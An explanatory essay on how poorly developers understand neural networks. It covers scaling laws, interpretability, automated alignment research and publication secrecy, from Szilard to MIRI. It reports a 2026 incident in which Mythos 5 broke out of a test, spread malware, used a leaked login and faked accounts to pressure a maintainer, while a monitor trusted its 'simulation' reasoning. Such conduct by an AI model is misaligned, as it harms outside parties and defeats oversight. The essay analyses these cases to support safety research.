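Anyone who used a delay to study machine intelligence would mostly be studying existing neural networks. These networks also test the idea that people come to understand intelligence by trying to create it. The companies that built them know a great deal about how to make a capable model but much less about why it does what it does.

### Abilities nobody designed

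Developers train a network by gradient descent. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a small increase would make the output more or less wrong, then moves the weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight, w, and the correct output for an input of 3 is 6. If w starts at 1, the output is 3, which is too low. With a suitable step size, training raises w to 1.9, then 1.99, and so on toward 2. The network now doubles numbers, although nobody wrote a rule for doubling.

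A language model goes through the same procedure with billions of weights. The program adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. The training text includes translations, chess games and proofs, so weights that capture something about French, chess or logic reduce the error. Programmers choose the data, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but they don't choose how the network represents a verb. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei compares this to growing a plant. The gardener provides water, sunlight and a trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape.

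*What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, from If Anyone Builds It, adds that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Understanding therefore isn't necessary for producing intelligence up to the human level, but this example doesn't show that a blind process will work quickly or keep working beyond that level. Gradient descent is much less wasteful than evolution, though, because it calculates which way to change each weight instead of trying random changes and keeping the ones that work.

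Deep learning shows that people can build AI systems well beyond what they understand. This doesn't refute the 2014 participant, who held that people need to build in order to understand, not that building is enough. The size of the gap depends on what one wants to understand: how capable the next model will be, why a model gave a certain answer, what it will do in a new situation, or why training works.

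### Predicting performance from scale

Developers are best at predicting a model's "loss", which measures how badly it predicts text. Loss falls smoothly as they add computing power and data, following curves called scaling laws. If each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 11%, models trained with 10 and 100 units of computing power will have 89% and 79% of the loss of a model trained with 1 unit. From these three results, a developer can forecast about 70% for 1,000 units before paying for that training run.

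Particular abilities are harder to predict than loss, which is an average over all kinds of text. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

AI abilities can seem to improve suddenly partly because of how people score tasks. If a task has 20 steps and all of them must be right, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds about 12% of the time, while one that is 99% reliable succeeds about 82% of the time. Steady improvement at each step therefore looks like a sudden leap on the whole task. Counting correct steps instead would smooth out the leap, but *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) notes that better measures remove only some of the irregularity,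 and larger models do worse on some tasks.

The same paper describes a more encouraging result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss is a good guide to ability as long as the pre-training data stays the same, even if the network's design changes. Loss would be a less reliable guide for a laboratory that changes its data with every generation, for example by having each model write training text for the next.

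*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast the scores of other networks, instead of searching for a formula. The network's average error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard type of curve. The forecasts are useful for planning a training run, but they come from another trained network and don't explain why a score will rise.

### Tracing one answer through a network

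Interpretability researchers look inside a model for the reasons behind its behavior. They can read every number in it, but most of its artificial neurons respond to a mix of unrelated concepts. Amodei explains that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, an arrangement called superposition.

For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if their activity is (1, 0) for "car", (0, 1) for "tree" and (−1, −1) for "violin". Neither neuron then stands for just one concept. This works only if the concepts rarely occur together, because all three at once add up to (0, 0), the same activity as when none is present.

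A method called the sparse autoencoder can recover the separate concepts:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record the activity in one part of it, which is a long list of numbers for each word.
2. They train a second, simpler network to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a large dictionary, which it learns during training.
3. They collect the passages in which a pattern is most active, and an AI system describes what the passages have in common. A pattern with a recognisable meaning is called a feature.
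4. They strengthen or weaken the feature inside the model and check whether the output changes as they expect.

The second network is trained to minimise

error in rebuilding the list + λ × total strength of the patterns used

where λ sets how strongly training favours short explanations. In the example, an activity of (1, 1) could be one part car and one part tree, or two parts car, two parts tree and one part violin. Both rebuild the list perfectly, but the total strength is 2 in the first case and 5 in the second, so training favours the first.

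Anthropic's researchers found features in a model that represent concepts as abstract as hesitation, both literal and figurative. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Researchers can then trace how features affect one another. In Amodei's example, someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin". Researchers could test whether the model had instead memorised the whole answer by replacing "Texas" with "California" inside it. A model that reasons in two steps should then answer Sacramento, while one that had memorised the answer should still say Austin.

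That explains one answer to one question. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, so the company had found perhaps 3% of them. It had also traced only a small number of these chains of features, called circuits, and Amodei expected a model to have millions.

The share of behaviour that researchers can explain differs from the share of features they have found. A few common features might account for much of what a model does, but a complete explanation requires every feature involved. If an answer depends on 100 features and researchers know 97% of all features, the chance that they know all 100 is about 5%, assuming each is equally likely to be known.

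### The target for 2027 and an unexplained case

Amodei's essay set Anthropic the goal that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. One exercise gave some reason for optimism. A team deliberately planted a flaw in a model, and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability. Amodei bet that within five to ten years interpretability would work like a medical scan, even for very advanced AI, but he worried that AI might become enormously powerful as early as 2026 or 2027.

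Interpretability had not reached the goal by late 2026. In September, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which its models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The most worrying involved Claude Mythos 5. The model had been told that the exercise had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. It published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked a login, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing its surroundings as a simulation.

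In July the company had accepted that reasoning as the explanation and reported that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It dropped this explanation after further experiments. Investigators showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. But during the incident, the model had clearly treated the evidence as real in its reasoning after only 1% of its actions.

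The investigators also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the network was real. When the model was about to commit to its plan, these signs increased how often it acknowledged that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Telling it plainly that the target was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Its stated belief about the simulation therefore cannot have been the main cause of what it did.

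Interpretability tools did little to reveal the real cause. One turned a model's internal activity into a paragraph of English, but the paragraph sometimes contained fabrications. Another gave only scores for single words. Together they provided weak evidence that some of the model's statements were more confident than its internal state. Anthropic put more trust in reading the model's written reasoning and asking it questions, although both depend on the model reporting accurately.

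Anthropic then searched the training records for Mythos 5 and found milder forms of biased reasoning. These fell from 3.4% of episodes to 2.0% as training went on, so the rewards did not seem to encourage them. The company found no single root cause and could not fully explain why Mythos 5 was so much worse than its other recent models. Its pre-release tests had also missed the problem. None of them had combined mixed signs about whether the situation was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution.

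Interpretability gave no warning of this serious problem in one of the company's own models, and didn't explain it afterwards. This is only one failure, so it doesn't show that interpretability misses most problems.

### Predicting conduct in new situations

Developers can measure how often a model misbehaves even when they can't explain why it does. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Such simulations are a sensible way to compare two models on familiar work.

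Testing is a weaker guide to rare events. If a kind of failure never appears in 54,000 independent tasks, testers can be 95% confident only that it happens less than about once in 18,000 tasks. A model that performs 10 million tasks a day could still fail in that way more than 500 times a day. This estimate also assumes that future tasks resemble the tested ones. OpenAI accepts that some failures appear only in real use, and has developed a method for finding them after they happen by looking for signs in users' reactions.

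Asking a model about its conduct doesn't solve the problem. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, ran security tests in which Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it, though no real harm resulted.

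Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5. A model's correct answer to a question about harm is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when it has a task to finish.

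Small changes in a situation can also greatly change what a model does. In Anthropic's September investigation, a reminder to stay within the permitted systems stopped Mythos 5 immediately in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier.

When Anthropic simulated the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when their reasoning described the surroundings as simulated, which they were. The test cannot show whether these models would behave well in a real network or find reasons to call it simulated too.

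Investigators may also lose some of the written reasoning they rely on. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, though OpenAI told Axios that this was not intentional.

### A theory of why learning works

A general theory would explain why training produces a network that works on new examples. A large network usually has many settings of its weights that fit the training data equally well, and some of them would fail on new examples. Gradient descent tends to find settings that also work on new examples.

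In very simple cases, researchers can work out exactly which solution training will find. Suppose a network has two weights, and the training data requires only that they add up to 2. The weights could be 2 and 0, or 1,000 and −998. If both start at zero, gradient descent changes them by the same amount at every step, so they end at 1 and 1, which is the solution with the smallest weights. The procedure and the starting point produce this result without any explicit instruction to keep the weights small.

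*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that enough results are accumulating for a real theory to emerge, which it calls "learning mechanics". It draws on five bodies of work, including simplified cases that people can solve. The paper expresses the hope that learning mechanics will relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology. Learning mechanics would describe general laws of training, while interpretability would describe the contents of a particular network.

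The theory is not yet mature, and the paper's title refers to it in the future tense. Even a mature theory might resemble the physics of gases, which predicts pressure very accurately without following any one molecule. A developer could use it to predict how quickly a network will learn from some data, yet still be unable to explain why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. It would be more useful for studying bootstrapping, because a law linking data, computing power and ability could show how quickly improvements to training run out.

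### Whether the lag is unusual

Steam engines ran for more than a century before anyone explained what limited them, so Amodei exaggerates when he writes in an essay that people's ignorance of their own AI systems is essentially unprecedented in the history of technology. He acknowledges in a footnote that people understand economies, snowflakes and brain development in principle but not in detail.

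Engineers arguably know more about neural networks than scientists know about most complicated things. They have the complete training program and can read every weight. They can also copy a model, put it back into the same situation and change one sentence, as Anthropic's investigators did. Psychologists can't do that with people. Such access makes an explanation much easier to test, but it doesn't guarantee one, as the study of the microprocessor showed.

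Engineers can also fix problems they cannot explain. In simulations of tasks that a model could finish only by breaking out of its assigned environment, Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic thinks the main reason is that it removed training exercises that rewarded cheating, though it has not confirmed this.

Some scholars go further and treat AI as a "normal technology". The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes their view that language models, like writing, the printing press and markets, are ways for people to use what others have learned, and that the models' effects will develop over time. People have relied on markets for thousands of years without being able to explain every price. The essay itself is less reassuring about relying on AI this way, because an AI system may do very well on one problem and fail on a similar one.

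The lag looks ordinary for a young technology, but the pace of improvement is less so. If the length of the tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every seven months, the slower end of METR's range, it will grow about 380-fold in five years. Amodei expected interpretability to take at least that long to become reliable. Researchers would then have to understand systems very different from the ones they developed their tools on. Bootstrapping would make this worse by shortening the time between generations, unless it sped up research into how the systems work just as much.

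### Whether AI can narrow the gap

AI already helps explain AI. It labels features, because nobody could read through 30 million of them. In Anthropic's search for further incidents, Claude reviewed the 9.2 million records that an initial scan of 481 million had flagged for signs of internet access. But AI can repeat the errors it is supposed to find. When Anthropic gave an AI monitor the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. Without that reasoning in the record, it flagged about 50%.

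The most impressive results come from Anthropic's automated alignment researchers, teams of AI agents that reduced ten measurable faults in small models and beat the methods people had proposed. Anthropic reports that their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. The human baseline came from 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on the relevant fault. Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave them up to eight hours to devise a method (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

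Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs, each from one of the researchers' ideas, and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no detectable difference. The agents' advantage may therefore come less from having better ideas than from being able to try so many, since running them costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

The scoring made it hard to succeed by fixing only part of a fault. Each fault had three to five tests, and the overall score was the geometric mean of the progress on each. A method that closed 40% of the gap on each of three tests scored 40%, while one that closed 90% on two and nothing on the third scored zero, although its ordinary average would have been 60%. When Chen and colleagues let agents work towards a single test instead, the improvement did not carry over to other tests.

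Even so, a good score doesn't show what has changed inside the model. Suppose a model states falsehoods under pressure, and after training it no longer does so on any test. It may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise the kind of pressure the tests apply. Its scores would be the same either way, but in the second case it could still lie under a new kind of pressure. Testing on unfamiliar examples, as Chen and colleagues did, makes the second explanation less likely, but only for situations somebody thought to test.

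The agents' work suggests that they improved the scores without always knowing what mattered. Their methods grew more complicated as each run went on, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the more complicated ones did no better or even did worse, so some additions were probably unnecessary. Training also made the models worse at following precise instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. The study's safeguard allowed these drops because it used so few test questions that it could rule out only larger ones.

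A method that works for unknown reasons may stop working when conditions change. For example, the results of Anthropic's earlier experiment on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one "vanished in production", in the words of a headline in The Decoder.

Automated researchers also can't start work on a fault until someone has discovered it and devised a test for it. Before the 2026 incidents, Anthropic was not closely tracking the biased reasoning it later found in Mythos 5, so agents would have had no score to improve. Now that the company has built tests for it, agents could probably help reduce it. Chen and colleagues name unknown faults, rare faults, and faults that appear only after days of work as limits of their approach. The agents could make about 150 attempts at each fault only because training was so short. If each attempt took three days, a team of five would need three months.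 Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

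## Whether better understanding leads to more building

Research into how AI systems work may also help people build more capable ones. The 2014 participant worried more broadly that learning about intelligence makes creating it look more feasible and more tempting, so people may discover whether it can bootstrap itself only after the risk has gone up.

Studying whether intelligence can bootstrap itself changes the danger only by changing what people do. If the estimated probability of bootstrapping is 30%, a decisive study has a 30% chance of raising that estimate to 100% and a 70% chance of lowering it to zero, so on average the estimate stays at 30%. But the study may draw more people into building, or it may help them stop or build safely.

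### When study adds to the danger

Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone will attempt to build a dangerous system, and that every attempt ends in disaster unless people call it off or make it safe. Suppose also that studying such systems raises the chance of an attempt to 25%. If what people learn prevents disaster in 40% of attempts, the chance of disaster falls to 0.25 × 0.6 = 15%. If it prevents disaster in only 10% of attempts, the chance rises to 22.5%. In this example, study reduces the risk only if it prevents disaster in more than a fifth of attempts.

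If the chance of an attempt is a without study and b with it, study lowers the expected harm only when it averts more than a fraction 1 − a/b of the harm that attempts would otherwise cause.

| Chance of an attempt without study | Chance with study | Share of attempts that study must avert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 25% | more than 20% |
| 20% | 40% | more than 50% |
| 90% | 100% | more than 10% |
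| 100% | 100% | any |

The participant's argument is therefore strongest when few people would otherwise build. If building is going ahead at full speed anyway, study can't add many attempts, though it could still make them happen sooner. Suppose someone will certainly build the system in ten years, and unrelated safety work is lowering the chance of disaster by 2 percentage points a year, from 60% now to 40% by then. If study makes the system arrive three years sooner, the chance of disaster is 46%, not counting any disasters the study averts. The study would have to avert about 13% of disasters to bring the chance back down to 40%.

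The first example may overstate the benefit of study, because it assumes that newcomers are as willing to stop as everyone else. People who start building out of curiosity or a desire for power may be less willing. If study prevents none of the extra attempts, it has to prevent more than a quarter of the original ones to reduce the total.

The participant also worried about how long the answer would take. Suppose the chance of an attempt is 2% a year, but rises to 2.5% once a study begins and stays there. After ten years, the study produces an answer that prevents 40% of later attempts. Over twenty years, the chance of disaster is about 33% with or without the study. If the answer takes only five years, the chance falls to about 30%.

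Whether research leads to more building also depends on what it finds. Evidence that intelligence can bootstrap itself would encourage ambitious people to start building it, even as it gave cautious people a reason to stop. News of nuclear fission gave physicists similarly conflicting reasons in 1939.

### The fission secret

In January 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard learned that neutrons could split uranium atoms. If each split released more than one new neutron, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard suggested to Fermi that they keep such work secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard recalled in *The Intellectual Migration* that both men wanted to be conservative. For Fermi that meant playing down the possibility, but Szilard "thought the conservative thing was to assume that it would happen". Szilard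 was following the same policy as the 2014 participant, and his assumption turned out to be right.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose team in Paris was working on the same problem. Szilard warned of bombs that would be extremely dangerous "in the hands of certain governments" and promised to cable if American physicists decided to stop publishing.

Weeks passed without a cable, and in March the French published their finding that uranium releases neutrons when it splits. Fermi and Szilard's group at Columbia University found the same thing independently that month. Szilard and Edward Teller persuaded a reluctant Fermi to delay the group's papers, and on 31 March their friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them until it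 was certain that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would share results privately. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan.

Joliot refused. He believed in open science, and his team feared that if others published first, it would lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The French also mistakenly thought the secret was out, because an American press release had reported neutrons from uranium in February. Those were delayed neutrons, which appear seconds after the split and are too few to sustain a chain reaction by themselves. Joliot later wrote to Szilard that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would work only if it covered every laboratory likely to study the question.

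In April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and both countries, and perhaps the Soviet Union, then started official research programmes. This is strong evidence for the participant's claim, because a discovery about nature made a weapon look feasible and governments began investigating the possibility within months.

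Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but a senior colleague persuaded him to keep it secret. German scientists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. Szilard also got Louis Turner to delay a paper predicting that reactors would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that could also undergo fission. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. By then Germany had defeated France, and scientists who had opposed censorship were changing their minds.

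The effect of this on the war is uncertain. MIRI's *New report* (2015), a summary of research on Szilard, concludes that his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation. But that project fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons.

Secrecy did not stop the Americans. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, Szilard and Fermi set out to produce a chain reaction themselves after the attempt at self-censorship collapsed. Szilard and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt that nuclear weapons were feasible. Keeping a discovery from a rival makes sense if the main danger is the rival's bomb, but it does not protect against a machine that would endanger everyone, whoever built it.

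### An institute that stopped publishing

In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares announced that the institute would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. It adopted this policy before it had found anything clearly dangerous. MIRI was looking for a new foundation for AI that people could understand and direct, as an alternative to gradient descent. Soares described the aim as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense.

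Soares could not tell whether the resulting insights would help people build more capable AI, and he compared two precedents. The first, interval arithmetic, replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. If a number lies between 3.9 and 4.1, its square root lies between 1.97 and 2.03. The method tracks possible errors but does not make computers faster, so publishing something like it would be safe. The second, probability theory, can't recognise a picture of a cat by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, so publishing an insight like it might do harm. Soares thought it very difficult to know in advance which kind an insight would be.

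MIRI also hoped that secrecy would speed up its own work. Its researchers had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not thought through, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Soares doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished ideas. He expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, including less scientific feedback and more difficulty attracting researchers and donors.

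In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. In 2024 MIRI made policy and communications its top priority.

This history doesn't show whether secrecy prevented any harm, since the ideas may have been useless to builders as well. Outside critics might have found a flaw sooner or spent years on the same dead end. Other organisations made AI far more capable without MIRI's unpublished work. Soares had accepted in 2018 that people could reach human-level AI without clear concepts, as evolution produced human intelligence without them. If builders can make progress by trial and error, keeping theory from them removes only part of the danger.

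### Interpretability and stronger models

Interpretability is a better test of the participant's claim, because researchers publish much of it openly and people who build AI read it. In the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's researchers described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a text has already mentioned Ada Lovelace, an induction head makes "Lovelace" a more likely next word when "Ada" appears again. The researchers gave six lines of evidence that these heads may account for much of a model's ability to learn from the text it is given.

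This work helped inspire H3, a new design for language models that appeared in December 2022. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the computation needed to relate the words of a text to one another grows with the square of the text's length (n²) in a standard model, but with n × log n in H3. Going from 1,000 words to 10,000 therefore takes 100 times as much computation in a standard model but only about 13 times as much in H3. A later design, Hyena, built on H3, and its paper cited the same research on induction heads.

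Readers of the case study disagreed about how much this mattered. One said that no advance credited to interpretability had yet contributed to the best models, because most attempts to build extra structure into neural networks stop helping as the networks grow. Another replied that interpretability had led to just as few improvements in alignment, and that more papers had tried to use it for capability. Both could be right, but little progress of either kind would be weak evidence about what happens if interpretability succeeds.

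In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), Soares predicted that success would help builders first. He thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve AI. But he expected researchers to find some before they understood models well enough to prevent a catastrophe, and wanted them to stop publishing openly before that point. One reader suggested that builders might become more interested in interpretability as training runs get more expensive, because trying out designs at random costs more and a good explanation of why a design works becomes more valuable.

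Companies have begun to use interpretability in training. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, wants to control what a model learns from each piece of training data. In February 2026 it published a method for reducing "hallucinations", false statements that a model makes up. Reducing them makes a model safer and also a better product. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes how the method uses a detector to look for signs of a hallucination in the model's internal activity, and uses the detector's output as a reward in further training.

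Such training could teach the model to fool the detector, and its developers would then understand it less well than before. Goodfire's Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath accept that the method is immature and that developers probably shouldn't use it on the most advanced models yet. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), also describes systematically using such findings to improve training as future work.

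Some attempts to make models easier to understand also make them less capable. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes that models designed to be interpretable from the start typically do worse than ordinary ones on large, complex tasks. Publishing those designs is unlikely to make companies race to build more capable models, but companies also have little reason to adopt them.

Capability gained through understanding might be safer than capability gained by trial and error. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* reports that Olah, an interpretability researcher, thinks better tools could let developers design models deliberately. Developers who knew why a model worked would also know more about how it might fail. Better understanding would then lead to more attempts and make a larger share of them safe, and whether it helped overall would depend on the balance between these effects.

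### Controlling what spreads

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the blueprint of a bomb, or a general idea. Merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. Drawing attention to a published idea can add to the risk, but so can clumsily trying to suppress it, because people may infer that the idea is valuable.

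Bostrom catalogues these hazards without weighing them against the benefits of knowledge, so his list isn't enough to decide what to publish. Proof that intelligence can bootstrap itself would be a hazardous idea by his definition, even without instructions for doing it. But the possibility has been public since Good's 1965 paper, and AI companies now openly discuss having their models build successors. Proof would mainly influence governments and investors who still have doubts.

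Differential technological development, another of Bostrom's proposals, means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Suppose safety research needs 12 more years and dangerous systems are 10 years away. A discovery that saves safety researchers three years and builders two would cut the gap from two years to one. It would also give governments two fewer years to negotiate a treaty. And someone has to estimate beforehand how much a discovery would speed up each group, which is very hard for the basic insights Soares had in mind.

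Researchers can also publish selectively, releasing harmless results and showing risky ones only to people they trust. Soares would welcome a network, spanning several organisations, whose members promise not to use what they learn to advance AI. As Joliot pointed out, withholding results works only if everyone who might make the discovery takes part. If ten laboratories each have a 10% chance of publishing the same result, the chance that it stays secret is only 35%. Researchers also give up credit by keeping quiet. Szilard proposed extra pay for young physicists who withheld their work, and Breit planned to publish the withheld papers eventually with their original dates.

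Secrecy also slows the safety work it is meant to protect. One reader of Soares's essay objected that interpretability depends on software tools, which improve as thousands of people use and fix them. That reader would accept AI being six months more advanced five years from now if everyone could then look inside their own models fairly easily.

More importantly, secrecy restrains only outsiders. Szilard wanted to keep his results from Germany, but an AI company may employ both the people who study its models and the people who make them more capable. The company can still use an unpublished discovery in its next model. To prevent that, it would need rules about how it uses what it learns as well as what it publishes.

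### Knowledge that favours safety

The most useful knowledge for safety would help people decide when to stop without helping them build more capable systems. Tests that reveal hidden faults come close to this, as do theorems that limit what any learner can do. Governments could use figures on how quickly efficiency is improving to judge whether self-improvement is accelerating, and rivals would learn little from those figures about how to achieve the same gains. A general theory of why training works is riskier because, although it might show whether bootstrapping would fade, it would also help companies choose which improvements to pursue.

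One commenter on the H3 case proposed that interpretability researchers focus on AI systems' values and how to influence them, because broad research produces more findings that are useful to builders. Another answered that broad research is more likely to uncover problems nobody had thought to look for. The biased reasoning in Mythos 5 was one such problem. Narrow research is therefore safer to publish but could miss the most important faults.

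Even knowledge about control can lead to more building. Delayed neutrons slow the growth of a chain reaction, which made reactors such as Fermi's pile much easier to control. Szilard dismissed their discovery as harmless, and they did not help make a bomb explode, but reactors produced the plutonium for the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. An AI system that people can reliably steer would likewise be safer to use and more attractive to build.

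In December 2026 the leading AI companies are already trying to automate their own research, so further study is unlikely to add many attempts. It could do good even if it prevented only a small share of them, provided it didn't bring the rest forward by much. The side effects would matter more during a pause. Suppose an international agreement cut the chance of an attempt to 5%, but discoveries made during the pause tempted some parties to break it and raised the chance to 8%. Those discoveries would have to prevent more than 37.5% of attempts to be worth making. Even at 8%, the world would be safer than without the agreement, but its members would have good reason to fund tests and research on limits before general theories of how to make AI learn.
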